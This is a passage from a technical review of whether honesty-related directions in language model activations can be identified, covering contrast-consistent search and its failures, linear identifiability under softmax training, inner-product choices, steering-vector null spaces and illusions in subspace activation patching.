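Real data and neural networks are not arbitrary, and a network trained in the ordinary way might never learn anything like the theorem's rival factors, which come from a strange chain of percentiles and rotations. Locatello and colleagues accept this. They say the theorem doesn't make the task impossible in practice, but success requires biases in both the method and the data. The method has to prefer certain solutions, and the data have to be such that those solutions are the true ones.

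Someone who relies on this reply should name the bias and show that it makes the results both consistent and correct. The variational autoencoders don't give consistent results. A method that always chose the direction in which activations vary most would be consistent, but it would find honesty only if honesty caused most of the variation, and we can't tell from unlabelled activations whether it does.

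Some biases provably narrow the possible solutions. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that if two factors are mixed by a conformal map, which preserves angles locally, then under some further assumptions the solution is unique up to a rotation. Contrastive pairs and sparsity are more practical candidates for language models, but nobody has a comparable proof that ordinary training makes honesty the easiest factor to find.

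### Contrast-consistent search

In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a well-known method that tries to find truth in a language model using an inductive bias from logic. They wanted to learn what a model knows without relying on human labels, which may be wrong, or unavailable for questions that people can't answer.

CCS turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of them is true, but the method doesn't use the information which. It first subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" activation and does the same for "No", to remove the obvious difference between the two words. It then trains a linear probe whose output is a number between 0 and 1. Let p⁺ be the output for "Yes" and p⁻ the output for "No". For each question, training minimises

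(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, the consistency term, is zero if the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. It would also be zero if both outputs were always 0.5, so the second term, the confidence term, penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A trained probe separates the questions into two groups but doesn't show which group is "true". As *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) notes, researchers therefore report the higher of the two possible accuracies.

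Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies this objective, although the hope was that few features other than truth would. For example, a probe can track whether a question mentions an animal by outputting 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No" if it does, and the reverse if it doesn't. The two outputs always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, the lowest possible value.

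Their second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It uses a symmetrical loss, which treats outputs near 1 as just as confident as outputs near 0. Replacing outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 with 0.1 and 0.8 then reverses the answer but leaves the loss unchanged. Making this swap for a chosen set of questions can therefore turn a probe into another with the same loss and any pattern of answers.

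Farquhar and colleagues compare their result to the one by Locatello and colleagues, and it has a similar limit. It shows that these probes exist, but a linear probe may be unable to express them, and training may not find them. Requiring the probe to be linear does little to rule them out when data are scarce, because a linear probe on 4,096 coordinates can usually fit almost any pattern of answers to a thousand training questions. Whether CCS finds truth then depends on which solution training reaches.

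### What the probes found instead

Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to the prompts to see which features training favours. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that do not use consistency: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction of greatest variance, and k-means, which sorts activations into clusters. They applied both simpler methods to the difference between the two activations in each pair.

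In the first experiment, the team gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, each film review twice, once followed by the statement that it was positive and once by the statement that it was negative. With ordinary prompts, all three methods identified the correct statements. The team then ended both texts in each pair with the same word, chosen at random from "Banana" and "Shed". Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and PCA and k-means sorted the pairs by the added word instead. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting point, also sorted the pairs by that word, some of them perfectly.

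Both texts contain the word, so a plain "Banana" direction would cancel from the difference between them. The difference can depend on the word only if the word changes how the model represents "positive" and "negative". This is an interaction like the vector c in the earlier honesty example.

The next distraction was more realistic. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on reviews and added her opinion, which was randomly positive or negative. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probes might track what Alice believes, or might only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word at the end of the text. The experiment doesn't distinguish these, so even the feature the probes found in place of truth is not fully identified.

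In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as disliking capitalism and always giving the wrong topic for texts about companies, but it never included her opinion on the text in question. Nearly half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer for companies, as Alice would, and performed relatively well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answers.

The effects varied between models. A version of T5 trained to follow instructions was less affected by the random words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times to mislead the probes. This fits the view that architecture and training supply useful biases, but it also means researchers would have to check for those biases in each new model.

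### Label-free methods since 2023

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested how much each term of the CCS objective contributes to probe accuracy. On Amazon reviews, probes trained with both terms reached 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the confidence term alone and 67% for the consistency term alone. The confidence term favours directions along which activations vary a lot, because a probe can't give confident answers where they hardly vary. The consistency term, which is the part based on the logic of truth, therefore contributed little, and CCS worked mainly because truth was a prominent difference between the paired texts.

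Schouten and Bloem then replaced CCS with a calculation that ranks all directions by how consistently they separate the two texts in a pair, relative to how much activations vary along them. This gives the same result on every run. It also shows when several directions score highly, which tended to happen on datasets where CCS accuracy depended on the random seed. On COPA, a set of questions about everyday causes and effects, the top direction seemed to follow whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. The second predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS probe. The ranking revealed the ambiguity without labels, but Schouten and Bloem had to look at the examples and the correct answers to learn what each direction represented.

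Newer methods use more of the model's abilities than CCS does. The one in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* searches for labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. Its accuracy was 90.9% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, compared with 63.0% for CCS, and 77% on school mathematics problems, compared with 67%. These results don't show that the method would find truth if another feature were more prominent.

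In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues studied that question using a range of methods, including CCS, PCA and a variant of the newer method that needs less computation. They used mathematics problems with one correct and one incorrect solution each, and added a distraction to one of the two at random. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. With political statements, the team asked for factual correctness, but the answers of nearly all methods matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts.

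Combining several unsupervised probes, or adding labels from easier questions, helped only in some cases. The failures would also be hard to notice in practice, because people use unsupervised methods when they have no correct answers to check against.

Farquhar and colleagues expect the problem to affect later methods as well as CCS. A language model benefits from representing what many different people believe, and each person's beliefs will be roughly consistent, so they would also pass a stricter consistency test. Burns had suggested that only a few features would look like truth, so researchers could list them and pick the right one. Researchers could in principle narrow even a list of a thousand candidates to one by using ten questions with known answers, if each question eliminated half of those left. The hardest candidates to separate are the model's own knowledge and its representation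 of what well-informed people believe. The two agree wherever those people are right, and researchers have correct labels only for those questions.

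## What next-token training fixes about linear structure

Label-free methods work on the activations of a finished model, but the model itself was trained with labels. At every position in a text, it had to predict the next token, and the actual next token was the label. This task constrains the last-layer activations more than the shape of the data does. Under a mild condition, it rules out the curved distortions that made nonlinear factors unrecoverable and leaves only linear ones. Linear distortions can still change the angles between directions, and they affect honest and misleading directions alike.

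### From an activation to a probability

Let f(x) be the last-layer activation for a context x, the text so far, after the model's final rescaling. The model also stores a vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The dot product f(x)·g(y) is the token's logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

The sum runs over all tokens y′. Training compares only these probabilities with real text, so it can't distinguish two sets of vectors that give the same dot products. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace f(x) with A f(x) and g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of the inverse of A. Then

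(A f)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g

and every prediction stays the same. Park and colleagues note that one can also add the same constant vector to all token vectors, because this multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor.

For example, suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and its vocabulary is "king", "queen" and their French counterparts "roi" and "reine". The first coordinate of each token vector stands for gender and the second for language. If the context vector is (2, 1) and A has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), then A maps the context vector to (3, 1), and A⁻ᵀ subtracts the first coordinate of each token vector from the second.

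| Word | Token vector | New token vector | Logit in both models | Probability in both models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, −1) | 2 | 0.24 |
| roi | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.09 |
| reine | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 0.64 |

### Equal predictions and linear maps

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that two models of the softmax form with the same number of coordinates, M, and the same predictions for every context can differ only by a linear change of this kind. The theorem also requires the differences between token vectors to span all M dimensions (the diversity condition), which takes at least M + 1 tokens. Llama 2 has more than enough, with 32,000 tokens for 4,096 dimensions, although in principle its token vectors could still lie in a smaller subspace.

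The proof is short. Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the sum in the softmax, and taking the logarithm leaves a linear equation:

log( p(queen | x) / p(king | x) ) = f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king))

In the second model of the example, the two coordinates of f(x) must therefore satisfy f₁ − f₂ = 2. The same equation for "roi" and "king" gives f₂ = 1, so f(x) can only be (3, 1). In general, M suitable pairs of tokens give M equations. If L and L′ are the matrices whose columns are the token differences in the two models, then L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x), and so

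f′(x) = L′⁻ᵀLᵀ f(x)

The matrix L′⁻ᵀLᵀ is the same for every context, so the relation is linear. In Nelson and colleagues' terms, this is a consistency result, because it relates two models to each other but doesn't relate either one to any true factors behind the text.

To test the result on real networks, Roeder and colleagues used canonical correlation, which finds linear maps that make two sets of activations as correlated as possible. The average correlation is 1 if each set is a linear function of the other and 0 if they are unrelated. On about 2,000 sentences, the last layers of four sizes of GPT-2 were much more strongly correlated than three earlier layers. This is consistent with the theorem, but the theorem doesn't cover these models because they differ in width and don't make identical predictions. In small image models, the correlation rose with the amount of training data and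 the size of the network.

### Directions with no effect on predictions

If the vocabulary in the example contained only "king" and "queen", the second coordinate of the context vector would not affect the predictions. The contexts (2, 1) and (2, 500) would give the same probabilities, and another model with the same predictions could have anything in that coordinate, including a curved function of the first. The diversity condition excludes such cases.

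In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) dropped the condition and let the two models' vectors have different numbers of coordinates. They proved that two models make the same predictions exactly when an invertible linear map relates the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products. When the predictions match, these parts have the same number of dimensions in both models, but the rest of the vectors can differ arbitrarily.

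Certain linear properties therefore hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. For example, suppose a researcher appends the question "Is the text written in English?" to a text. In some models, a linear probe on the activation *before* the question can give the same probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model gives after it. Under conditions that keep the relevant directions within the part of activation space that affects predictions, the same is true of every model with the same predictions.

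Replacing the question with "Is this statement true?" gives something close to what a lie detector needs. But the theorem doesn't establish whether any model has the property, and the probe would only recover the model's answer to the question, which could be a lie.

A model's predictions also determine whether some directions are parallel. Within the part of the vector space that affects predictions, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when log(p(easy)/p(easiest)) is a fixed nonzero multiple of log(p(lucky)/p(luckiest)) in every context. One could check this from the model's outputs alone. Elsewhere in the space the steps need not be parallel, yet researchers often find parallel steps when they plot the vectors along their main directions of variation. Marconato and colleagues suggest that real models may happen to satisfy the diversity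 condition, or that the architecture or training algorithm favours some of the equivalent models over others.

### Angles between directions

Equivalent models can differ in the angles between their vectors. In the first model of the example, adding (1, 0) to the context vector makes the feminine words more likely, and adding (0, 1) makes the French words more likely. These two steering vectors are at right angles. In the second model, the vectors with exactly the same effects are (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The step from "king" to "queen" also changes and is now (1, −1), which is 135 degrees from the step from "king" to "roi", (0, 1). If the upper right entry of A were 10 instead of 1, the angle between the steering vectors would be less than 6 degrees.

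So even complete knowledge of a model's predictions would not determine the cosine similarity between its honesty and sycophancy directions. To call two directions orthogonal, one first has to choose an inner product,

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀM v

where M is now a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive squared length. The ordinary dot product is the choice M = I, the identity matrix.

Yao and colleagues point out that any invertible linear map still preserves the dimension of a subspace and whether one subspace contains another. Methods for finding directions differ in how A affects them. The difference in means v becomes Av, so this method finds corresponding directions in both models. Principal component analysis depends on variances, which A can change, so the directions it finds in the two models may not correspond. A probe trained with a penalty on large weights has the same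 problem.

One could object that a researcher studies one trained model, and its angles are facts about that model. Yao and colleagues accept this, but they ask anyone who generalises from such angles to show that they stay the same across random seeds and training runs. The objection has some force at the last layer, because the theorems treat f and g as arbitrary functions, and a real architecture may be unable to produce every transformed version. It is weaker inside an attention head, which compares "query" and "key" vectors by their dot products. In the standard design, multiplying the query weights by an invertible matrix and the key weights by its inverse transpose gives another network of the same architecture that computes the same function. The angle between two keys therefore depends on which of these networks training produced.

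### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues propose choosing M based on what concepts mean. They call two concepts causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender (male or female) and language (English or French) are separable, since all four combinations exist. Changing a word from English to French is not separable from changing it from English to Russian, because a word can't undergo both changes. They define a causal inner product as one that makes every pair of causally separable concepts orthogonal.

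Finding such an M directly would require the directions of thousands of concepts, so Park and colleagues add an assumption. If one picks a word uniformly at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept should carry no information about its value on a separable one. For instance, learning that the word is French shouldn't help anyone guess whether it refers to a man or a woman. (Their proof needs only a lack of correlation.) They also assume that there are enough mutually separable concepts to span the whole space. A valid choice is then

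M = Cov(g)⁻¹

the inverse of the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

In the first model of the example, this gives M = 4I, so gender and language remain orthogonal. In the second, M has the rows (8, 4) and (4, 4), and the inner product of (1, −1) and (0, 1) is again 0, although their ordinary dot product is −1. This holds in general because the covariance changes with A in a way that cancels A's effect. Multiplying by M also turns steps between tokens into steering vectors. In the second model, (1, −1) becomes (4, 0) and (0, 1) becomes (4, 4), which point along the steering vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1). *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses this link to place contexts and tokens in one shared space.

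The choice of M is still partly arbitrary. Requiring separable concepts to be orthogonal leaves one free number per dimension, or 4,096 for the version of Llama 2 that Park and colleagues studied. They say they have no principle for setting these numbers. In the example, giving language 100 times the weight of gender would keep the two orthogonal, but the angle between the steps from "king" to "queen" and from "king" to "reine" would grow from 45 to 84 degrees.

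*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes a sharper criticism, based on rerunning experiments from a follow-up study that applied this inner product to Gemma-2B. Words for joy came out roughly orthogonal to words for sadness, although one would expect opposites to have a negative inner product. Made-up categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", also came out roughly orthogonal, as did even random, untrained token vectors. Using Cov(g)⁻¹ amounts to rescaling the vectors so that they vary equally in all directions, and in high dimensions most pairs of vectors are then nearly orthogonal anyway.

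This makes orthogonality under this inner product weak evidence about how the model represents two concepts, though it doesn't refute the definition. The criticism also points out that the framework defines a concept by pairs of single tokens, and it's unclear what pairs would define truthfulness or sycophancy. It's also not obvious that truthfulness and sycophancy are separable, since agreeing with a user's false belief is often dishonest. An inner product that made them orthogonal by definition would assume they are separable without evidence.

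### When predictions are only nearly equal

Two separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions. The usual measure of how far they differ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from the first model, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models assign to each token. Ordinary training reduces the KL divergence between the model and the text. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small while their activations are far from linearly related.

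Their construction can be pictured in two dimensions. The token vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each context vector lies close to the vector of its most likely token. A second model has the same tokens in a different order around the circle, and each context vector moves with its token. Both models then give the same token the highest probability in every context, but the next most likely tokens differ because they are that token's neighbours on the circle. Making all token vectors longer pushes the probabilities of these other tokens towards zero, so the two models' predictions converge although their arrangements stay different. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the canonical correlation never exceeded 0.001.

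A similar reordering appeared in two image classifiers trained in the same way. One placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were almost equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but their canonical correlation was only 0.55. However, the KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so their predictions were also rather different. In other experiments from the same work, wider networks had more similar activations, which suggests that the worst cases may be less common in large models.

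A different measure of closeness does give a guarantee. In *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026) used the root-mean-square difference between the two models' logits, after shifting each model's logits to average zero. This counts rare tokens as much as common ones. They proved that if this distance is small, the models' representations have a high canonical correlation, and a concept that a linear probe can read from one model can be read almost as well from the other by another probe.

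The KL divergence also limits the logit distance d if every token has at least some minimum probability τ:

d² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) · KL

But with 32,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/32,000, so the factor in front of the KL divergence is at least 14 million.

The difference appeared in "student" image classifiers trained to imitate a "teacher". The teacher had learned to recognise 33 classes of birds and also attributes such as crest colour. Students trained to minimise the KL divergence recognised the classes at least as well as the teacher, but linear probes on their activations identified the attributes little better than guessing. Probes on one kind of student trained to match the logits came within 17 percentage points of the teacher's accuracy. If language models behave similarly, a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one could give nearly the same answers, yet even a newly trained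 honesty probe might not work on its last layer.

### Earlier layers

All of these theorems concern the last layer, which is a poor place to steer for honesty. Adding a fixed vector v to f(x) changes the logit of each token y by v·g(y), whatever the context. If such a vector raises the logit of "Canberra" relative to "Sydney" when the question is about Australia's capital, it does so by the same amount when the question is which city has the Harbour Bridge. For the effect to depend on the question, one has to add the vector at an earlier layer and let the later layers process it. Those layers are nonlinear, so the proof by logarithms no longer works. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) list identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

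Maiorca and colleagues prove one result that extends beyond the last layer: two sufficiently smooth models with nearly the same predictions must respond similarly to small changes in their input vectors. This constrains how strongly each input token influences the output, but it doesn't determine which directions the intermediate layers use to represent anything.

### Why this does not single out honesty

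Even at the last layer and with exactly equal predictions, the theorem only matches directions in one model with directions in another. If a is the honesty direction and b the hedging direction in the first model, the linear map A takes them to Aa and Ab in the second. It also takes the mixture a + b to A(a + b), and the predictions alone can't identify which of these pairs represents honesty. That requires labels or experiments. A match up to a linear map is too weak for steering, which should change honesty alone.

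Comparing models would not reveal a wrong choice either. With the original honesty data, the difference in means would be 2(a + b) in the first model and 2A(a + b) in the second, and A maps the first mixture exactly onto the second.

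## Different steering vectors with the same effect on behaviour

The theorems on next-token training compare different models, whereas a researcher steering one trained model works with fixed activations. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) argues that the researcher still can't identify a unique steering vector, for honesty or anything else, from the model's behaviour, because infinitely many others have the same effect. The mathematics is correct, but its key premise is doubtful for real models, and the paper's experiments don't test that premise directly.

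### The null-space argument

Suppose the researcher adds α·v to the activation at one layer while the model processes a prompt x, and records the outputs, for example the logits of the next token. If α is small enough, the outputs change in proportion to it:

o(x, αv) ≈ o(x, 0) + α·J(x)v

J(x) is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with coordinate j of the activation. It depends on the prompt because the later layers are nonlinear.

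The next premise is that J(x) has a nontrivial null space, so J(x)v₀ = 0 for some nonzero vectors v₀. This space has dimension d − r, where d is the number of coordinates and r, the rank of J(x), is the number of independent directions that affect the outputs.

The proposition states that, without further assumptions, every steering vector v has infinitely many observationally equivalent alternatives that are not multiples of it. To prove it, take a v₀ from the null space that is not a multiple of v, and any number β. Then

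J(x)(v + βv₀) = J(x)v + βJ(x)v₀ = J(x)v

so v + βv₀ has the same effect as v, and each β gives a different vector.

For example, suppose the activation has three coordinates and the two outputs measure how strongly the model favours an honest answer and a hedged one. For a question about Australia's capital, suppose the Jacobian has the rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). Its null space consists of the multiples of (1, 1, −1). The vector (2, 0, 0) raises the honesty output by 2 and doesn't change the hedging output. Adding (1, 1, −1) to it once gives (3, 1, −1), and subtracting it four times gives (−2, −4, 4), both of which have exactly the same effect as (2, 0, 0). For a medical question, suppose the rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1) instead.

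| Steering vector | Cosine with (2, 0, 0) | Change in (honesty, hedging), capital question | Change in (honesty, hedging), medical question |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, 0) | 1 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (3, 1, −1) | 0.90 | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| (−2, −4, 4) | −0.33 | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) |

An early version of the paper adds a second proof, which uses the kind of symmetry that affects query and key vectors. Multiplying the activations by an invertible matrix A and adjusting the next layer's weights to compensate turns v into Av. But this changes the model, and the paper acknowledges that the proof doesn't give two equivalent vectors for a model whose weights are frozen.

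### Do all prompts share a null space?

The three vectors have different effects on the medical question, and the last one makes the model less honest. No nonzero vector lies in the null spaces of both Jacobians, so these two prompts are enough to identify v. The proposition holds for many prompts only if some nonzero v₀ lies in all of their null spaces. The early version correctly states that collecting more prompts doesn't help when they share a null space, but whether they share one still has to be established.

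Nothing in the shape of the Jacobian forces a null space to exist, because a model has many more tokens in its vocabulary than coordinates in its activations. The residual stream also makes it harder for a direction to disappear. As *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) writes it, the Jacobian of a single layer is

J = I + ∂f/∂h

where f is what the layer adds and the identity matrix I stands for what it passes on unchanged. A layer therefore removes a direction completely only if its own contribution cancels that direction exactly.

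Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for a subspace of GPT-2 Small's residual stream after layer 8 that has no effect on any later component, and found none. The effects of several components could still cancel in the output, so this doesn't quite rule out a subspace that leaves the output unchanged. For a single prompt, some directions certainly do leave it unchanged. For instance, if a model rescales activations to a fixed length, adding a vector parallel to the last layer's activation has no effect, but that direction is different for every prompt.

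Directions with a weak effect are much easier to find than null directions. The singular values of a Jacobian measure how strongly the outputs respond along a set of perpendicular directions, and a null direction has a singular value of zero. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) averaged the Jacobian at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B over prompts and found that its singular values fall rapidly, so a few directions account for most of the effect. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) computed exact Jacobians from the middle layer to the last layer of four models, on 96 prompts that included six languages and program code, and described the singular values by power laws, which keep falling but never reach zero.

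A matrix can therefore have a small effective rank and no null space. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the square of the largest. If one singular value is 10 and the other 4,095 are 1, the stable rank is about 42, but changing the input in any direction still changes the output.

Version 4 of Venkatesh and Kurapath's paper reports ranks of only 57 to 139, but these come from the covariance of activations over 200 prompts, so they don't show that the other directions, well over a thousand, have no effect. A covariance matrix computed from 200 prompts has a rank of at most 200 for any model. It also measures the directions in which activations vary between prompts, while the Jacobian measures the directions to which later layers respond. Adding a vector along a direction could change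 the answer drastically even if activations never vary along that direction.

The paper's claims changed considerably between its first version and its fourth. An early version said that roughly 3,200 out of 4,096 directions affect the outputs. It also suggested that researchers could remove the ambiguity by requiring a vector to stay consistent from layer to layer, arguing that a null vector at one layer generally doesn't stay null at the next. The chain rule contradicts that argument. The Jacobian from one layer to the outputs is the Jacobian from the next layer to the outputs multiplied by the Jacobian between the two layers. So if a small change at the first layer has no effect on the outputs, the change it produces at the next layer has none either.

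### Experiments with perpendicular vectors

In version 4 of their paper, Venkatesh and Kurapath tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B on five traits, with 50 contrastive pairs per trait. They added a random perpendicular vector to each steering vector and compared how strongly the trait appeared in the model's text with and without the addition. They measured the change using Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. Most of the values were below 0.2, the conventional value for a small effect.

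A random vector perpendicular to v is not a null vector, however, because perpendicular only means that its dot product with v is zero. Even if the highest reported rank, 139, were the true rank of the Jacobian in Qwen's 2,048 dimensions, a random vector would have about 7% of its squared length, or a quarter of its length, in the directions that affect the output. It should then move the logits much less than a well-aimed steering vector of the same length, but in Qwen it moved them about as much. Adding it changed the output substantially, though the trait score mostly didn't reflect the change.

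A small d doesn't establish equivalence either. Suppose steering raises a model's average honesty score from 0.50 to 0.53, and the scores have a standard deviation of 0.2. Then d is 0.15, and by the same standard, steering would be equivalent to doing nothing. To support equivalence, researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference matters, then show that the data rule out differences of that size. They would also have to compare the effect of the addition with the effect of v itself.

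The early version tested formality, politeness and humour, with ten random perpendicular vectors per trait. These vectors *on their own* scored between 96% and 101% as high as v, but according to the null-space argument, a null vector on its own should leave the model unsteered. The simplest explanation is that the score was about as high without steering, in which case the experiment could not have detected a difference between good and bad steering vectors. The early version also predicted that the scores under v and under the altered vector would be highly correlated across outputs, but the correlations were only 0.02 to 0.41.

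Version 4 also reports a ratio R of about 0.71 between two changes in the logits, but this ratio can arise without any null space. The changes come from displacements of different lengths. One is as long as v and the other is √2 times as long, since the sum and difference of two perpendicular vectors of equal length are each √2 times as long as either vector. If the logits changed in proportion to the length of the displacement, whatever its direction, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71.

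Another experiment extracted vectors from the same pairs using either the difference in means or the first principal component. The cosines between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, so the methods often gave very different directions. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, but even flipping −0.54 to +0.54 leaves an angle of 57 degrees. For truthfulness, the cosine was near 0.7 with in-distribution prompts, so the disagreement also depends on the prompts, as it does when researchers compare vectors from different types of prompt. These results show that the same data can give different vectors depending on the method, but they would support the null-space argument only if both vectors had the same effect on the outputs. Otherwise, the principal component may simply reflect a different source of variation.

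### What behaviour can determine

A weaker claim holds despite these objections. Behaviour determines a steering vector at most up to the directions that don't affect the measured behaviour. The number of such directions depends on what the researcher records. With complete logits on varied prompts, there may be none. But most evaluations of steering reduce each answer to a single score. For small vectors, the score on one prompt then gives one linear equation for v. A hundred prompts give at most 100 equations for the 4,096 coordinates of a vector in Llama-3.1-8B, so at least 3,996 dimensions remain undetermined. More prompts reduce this number only if they add new equations, and similar prompts may give nearly the same equation.

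A milder version of the problem arises when the outputs respond only weakly to changes along some direction. If they respond a thousand times less along one direction than along another, an error in v along the weak direction has to be a thousand times larger to change the outputs as much. Researchers can in principle measure the component of v along the weak direction, but ordinary noise in the outputs will usually hide it.

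This ambiguity is mostly harmless when the goal is to control behaviour. Someone who wants honest answers can use either of two vectors that produce them, as long as the prompts and steering strength are similar to those tested. Two vectors with the same honesty score may still differ in side effects that the score doesn't measure. A large vector can also move the activation outside the range where the linear approximation holds, and a component that had no effect at low strength may then affect behaviour.

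The ambiguity is a problem for interpretation. The cosine between an honesty vector and a sycophancy vector depends partly on components that the tests never constrained. A vector that steers well also may not work as a probe. On the activation (1, 0, 0), the vector (2, 0, 0) from the example gives a score of 2 and (−2, −4, 4) gives −2, although both steer the capital question in the same way.

One could choose the shortest of the equivalent vectors, which in the example is (4/3, −2/3, 2/3). That gives a unique answer, but only by convention, and rescaling the axes would change which vector is shortest.

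### An illusion in subspace patching

Adding a fixed vector is only one way to intervene on a direction. In activation patching, researchers run a model on one prompt and replace part of its activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. To patch along a single direction v of length 1, they replace the activation h_B by

h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

where h_A is the activation on the other prompt. If the model's answer changes to fit prompt A, it is tempting to conclude that the model stores the relevant information along v.

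Here a null component is no longer harmless, because it changes the dot products that determine how far the activation moves, even though the outputs still don't depend on it. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes a number x, computes h = (x, 0, x), and outputs y = 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output doesn't depend on h₁. Changing h₂ would change the output, but h₂ is always zero, so they call this direction dormant. x therefore reaches the output only through h₃.

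Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves h₃, the coordinate the network normally uses, unchanged. For x = 1, the activation is (1, 0, 1), and for x = 5 it is (5, 0, 5). Copying the component along v from the second into the first gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as if x had been replaced with 5. This happens because h₁, which the output ignores, differs between the two inputs, so the patch changes h₂, which is normally 0 but affects the output when it isn't.

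The same network shows why the covariance of activations can't stand in for the Jacobian. Its activations vary only along (1, 0, 1), so the covariance matrix has rank 1 and its entries for h₂ are all zero, even though h₂ has the strongest effect of the three coordinates.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences in which, for example, Mary and John visit a store and John then hands some milk to someone. The model should supply the name "Mary". Earlier work had identified which parts of the model do this and found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the answer as intended. They applied it to both the MLP's hidden activations and the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP has 3,072 hidden coordinates but writes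 only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so the map from one to the other has a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions.

| Patched part | Average reduction in the preference for the correct name | Answers changed to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction without its null component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
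| Residual-stream direction without the part that three key attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A reduction above 100% means the model came to prefer the wrong name on average. Removing the null component destroyed most of the MLP direction's effect, and patching the whole MLP slightly increased the model's preference for the correct name. The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. The team even found an MLP direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a successful patch has located something the model learned.

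### The reply and later work

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how a network represents information across many coordinates, and that activations naturally vary along directions the next layer ignores. They also object that the test for an illusion fails on the small network, whose genuine direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a null part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, which is only 20% of the full effect, so the test would classify the genuine direction as illusory.

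That figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues note that the original code rescales it to length 1, and they expect this to make the result worse. In fact, rescaling improves the result, because the patched activation becomes (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. But the test still can't distinguish the genuine direction from the illusory one in this network, with or without rescaling. After rescaling, both pass, because the remainder of the illusory direction also points along (0, 2, 1). Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one.

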